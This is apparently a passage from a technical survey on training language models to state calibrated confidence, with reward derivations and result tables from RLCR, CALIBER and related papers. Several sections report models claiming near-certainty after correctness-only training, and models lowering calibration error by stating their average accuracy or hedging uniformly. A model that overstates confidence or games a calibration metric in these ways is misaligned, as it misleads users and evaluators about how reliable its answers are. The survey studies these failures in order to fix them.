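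Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they asked the trained model for its confidence, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, and an ECE and Brier score of 0.37 each. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence would get these same values, so the trained model apparently claimed near-certainty about almost everything.

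### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks create a similar incentive, because developers use the scores to choose between models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Guessing is always the better strategy on such a test, because a guess might be right.

They propose telling the model what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect

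$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). At a 60% chance of being right, answering would lose 0.6 points on average, so the model should decline.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and gave no final answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

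| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Every model did worse with the safeguard when measured by accuracy alone. But when the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the models used their second attempt to pick the better answer instead of declining. Stating the penalty did not by itself make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by always writing "I don't know".

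*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies that new incentives cannot remove the cause of hallucination, because a language model has no access to the world and cannot detect when its text lacks grounding. This claim is too strong, since probes have separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance, which means models contain some information about their errors.

A more serious objection is that this information may not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28%. They report that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between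 0.70 and 0.85. The loss may be smaller in mathematics, where the probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on one model had an AUROC above 0.9.

The two arguments are compatible because incentives affect whether a model acts on its uncertainty, while discrimination determines how many right answers it loses by declining. Yona and colleagues recommend that models give uncertain answers with an honest statement of doubt instead of declining, which avoids much of that loss. For a model to learn this, training has to score the statement as well as the answer.

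### A reward that is highest for honest confidence

Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the confidence the model states. The reward that Damani and colleagues use is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq-q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

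The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. At $p = 0.6$, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6, 0.27 for stating 0.9 and 0.20 for stating 1.

The reward also favours the answer most likely to be right, because a model that states its confidence honestly has an expected reward of $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is right. If the model gives 1296 a 60% chance of being the product of 48 and 27, and 1286 a 40% chance, its expected reward is 0.36 for answering 1296 and 0.16 for answering 1286.

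Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the calibration term $-(q-c)^2$, a model could get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, would get −0.24 on average. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, brings the problem back even with the correctness term. The 60% answer then gets about −0.07 on average, which is still less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

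This derivation describes the best possible result, but training may not reach it smoothly. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that accuracy and calibration conflict as training goals in an overconfident model if its right answers tend to be its more confident ones. Strengthening right answers also raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. The paper's method, DCPO, therefore applies the accuracy reward and the calibration reward to different tokens.

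### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them, so the model often lacked evidence. After reasoning, the model wrote an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. The "unfamiliar" columns show averages over six other question sets, from trivia to graduate-level science.

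| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: ECE | Unfamiliar: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RL, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On unfamiliar questions, it roughly halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still high. On some sets of unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in competing answers also added up to more than 100%, which cannot be right when only one answer is correct.

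Most of the benefit came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the uncertainty analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the model trained for correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Confidence before and after thinking

A model can state its confidence before or after it thinks. Beforehand, it can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, while afterwards it can judge a particular answer and the trace that led to it. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state both confidence figures, with a separate target for each.

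Suppose the model tries 48 × 27 eight times and gets five right. The target before thinking is 5/8, or 0.625, on all eight attempts. The target after thinking is 1 on the five right attempts and 0 on the three wrong ones. For attempt $i$ out of $N$, with stated confidences $q_i^{\text{pre}}$ and $q_i^{\text{post}}$, the two calibration rewards are

$$1-\left(q_i^{\text{pre}}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j\right)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\left(q_i^{\text{post}}-c_i\right)^2$$

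Training has three stages.

1. The model learns the output format through SFT and RL, so that it reliably writes both figures.
2. A warm-up rewards only the format and the confidence before thinking. It lasts 400 of the 500 calibration steps for a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 steps for one with 30 billion.
3. The remaining steps add the rewards for a correct answer and for confidence after thinking.

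The warm-up is necessary because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and the confidence stated before thinking has the same target in all of them. If the model states similar figures each time, the rewards hardly differ and it learns little. Without the warm-up, the stated figures collapsed to a handful of values.

Finlay and colleagues trained two Cohere models on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They compared CALIBER with versions of earlier methods in the same set-up. The table shows confidence after thinking. Only BigMathDigits contains the familiar type of problem.

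| Model | Question set | CALIBER accuracy | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | BigMathDigits | 78.0% | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.753 | 0.806 |
| 7B | GPQA | 38.2% | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.601 | 0.585 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.655 | 0.669 |
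| 30B | BigMathDigits | 81.7% | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.807 | 0.797 |
| 30B | GPQA | 58.0% | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.618 | 0.731 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.808 | 0.857 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.670 | 0.673 |

CALIBER had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than RLCR in all eight comparisons, but a higher AUROC in only five. On BigMathDigits, models trained with CALIBER were 0.9 and 1.6 points less accurate than those trained for correctness alone. The researchers discarded responses with repetitive loops before scoring, so these results exclude looping failures.

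One experiment swapped CALIBER's targets to test whether the choice matters. On familiar problems, the swapped 7B version had a slightly better ECE than CALIBER (0.024 against 0.028). On unfamiliar sets, CALIBER had the better ECE in all six comparisons, such as 0.025 against 0.143 for the 30B model on GPQA. These results support CALIBER's choice of targets, but the training schedules also differed. The swapped version received a reward for correct answers throughout training, while CALIBER received none during its warm-up.

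### Lower calibration error without better self-monitoring

A model can lower its calibration error without learning to judge individual answers. One method Finlay and colleagues tested asks for confidence only before thinking. It gave the 30B model an ECE of 0.023 on BigMathDigits, but an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than chance. The model had probably learned to state its average accuracy, about 83%, for every problem.

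A model can look more convincing by learning its typical accuracy on each topic. Suppose it gets 80% of algebra problems and 40% of geometry problems right, and always states those figures. On an equal mix, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.71, even though it never checks an answer. That AUROC is close to several values in the tables. As with probes, a researcher can rule this out by comparing the model's stated confidence in right and wrong answers to the *same* question.

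In CALIBER, the 7B model's confidence on unfamiliar sets rose during thinking by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. The trace therefore moved its confidence in the right direction, but only slightly, so much of the final figure seems to come from the estimate it made before thinking.

Longer training can make discrimination worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that ECE and Brier scores improve under RLCR and two related methods, while AUROC, which measures discrimination, declines. The models produce few different confidence values per question, and RL can reinforce only the values they produce. Adding an SFT stage before RL doubled the variety of values and improved all three measures. Finlay and colleagues could have missed such a decline because they chose which checkpoint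 of each model to report partly by its AUROC.

Verbal expressions of doubt carry a similar risk. A model that adds "I might be wrong" to every answer gives the user no information about which answers are less reliable. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question names someone obscure. They want hedges to match the model's own uncertainty, judged by how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Such hedges would be more informative, but they would not flag errors that the model repeats every time.

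Some results suggest a real improvement. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, a model gave low confidence for most of its remaining errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The paper's explanation is that the model already contained a signal of whether its answers were correct, and training made its stated confidence reflect that signal better.

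### Correcting confidence after training

A developer can also leave the reasoning model unchanged and correct its confidence afterwards. The simplest way is to grade a sample of its answers and replace each stated confidence with the accuracy of the sampled answers given with that confidence. If a model always reports 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time, the corrected figure is always 63%. This removes the average error on similar questions, but it doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones because they all get the same figure. On a new set of questions where the model gets only 5% right, the corrected figure would be 58 percentage points too high.

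A classifier can do better because it reads each question and response. Damani and colleagues trained one, as large as the reasoning model, to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. They also trained a probe, which needs much less compute, on that model's internal states.

| Training data | Source of confidence | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
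|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Classifier | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | Probe | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On familiar mathematics, the classifier matched RLCR's calibration and was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. RLCR caught up on AUROC only when a short SFT stage came first, and that stage reduced its accuracy on unfamiliar questions from 50.9% to 43.8%. For a system that handles one known type of problem, correcting confidence after training may therefore be the better choice, if the developer can run a second large model.

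RLCR did better on unfamiliar questions, though its advantage after mathematics training was modest, with an ECE of 0.25 against 0.27 for a second classifier trained on squared error. How far a correction transfers also depends on how different the new questions are. The TriviaQA probe for Qwen3-14B stayed well calibrated on three other question sets, but they all contained short factual questions too.
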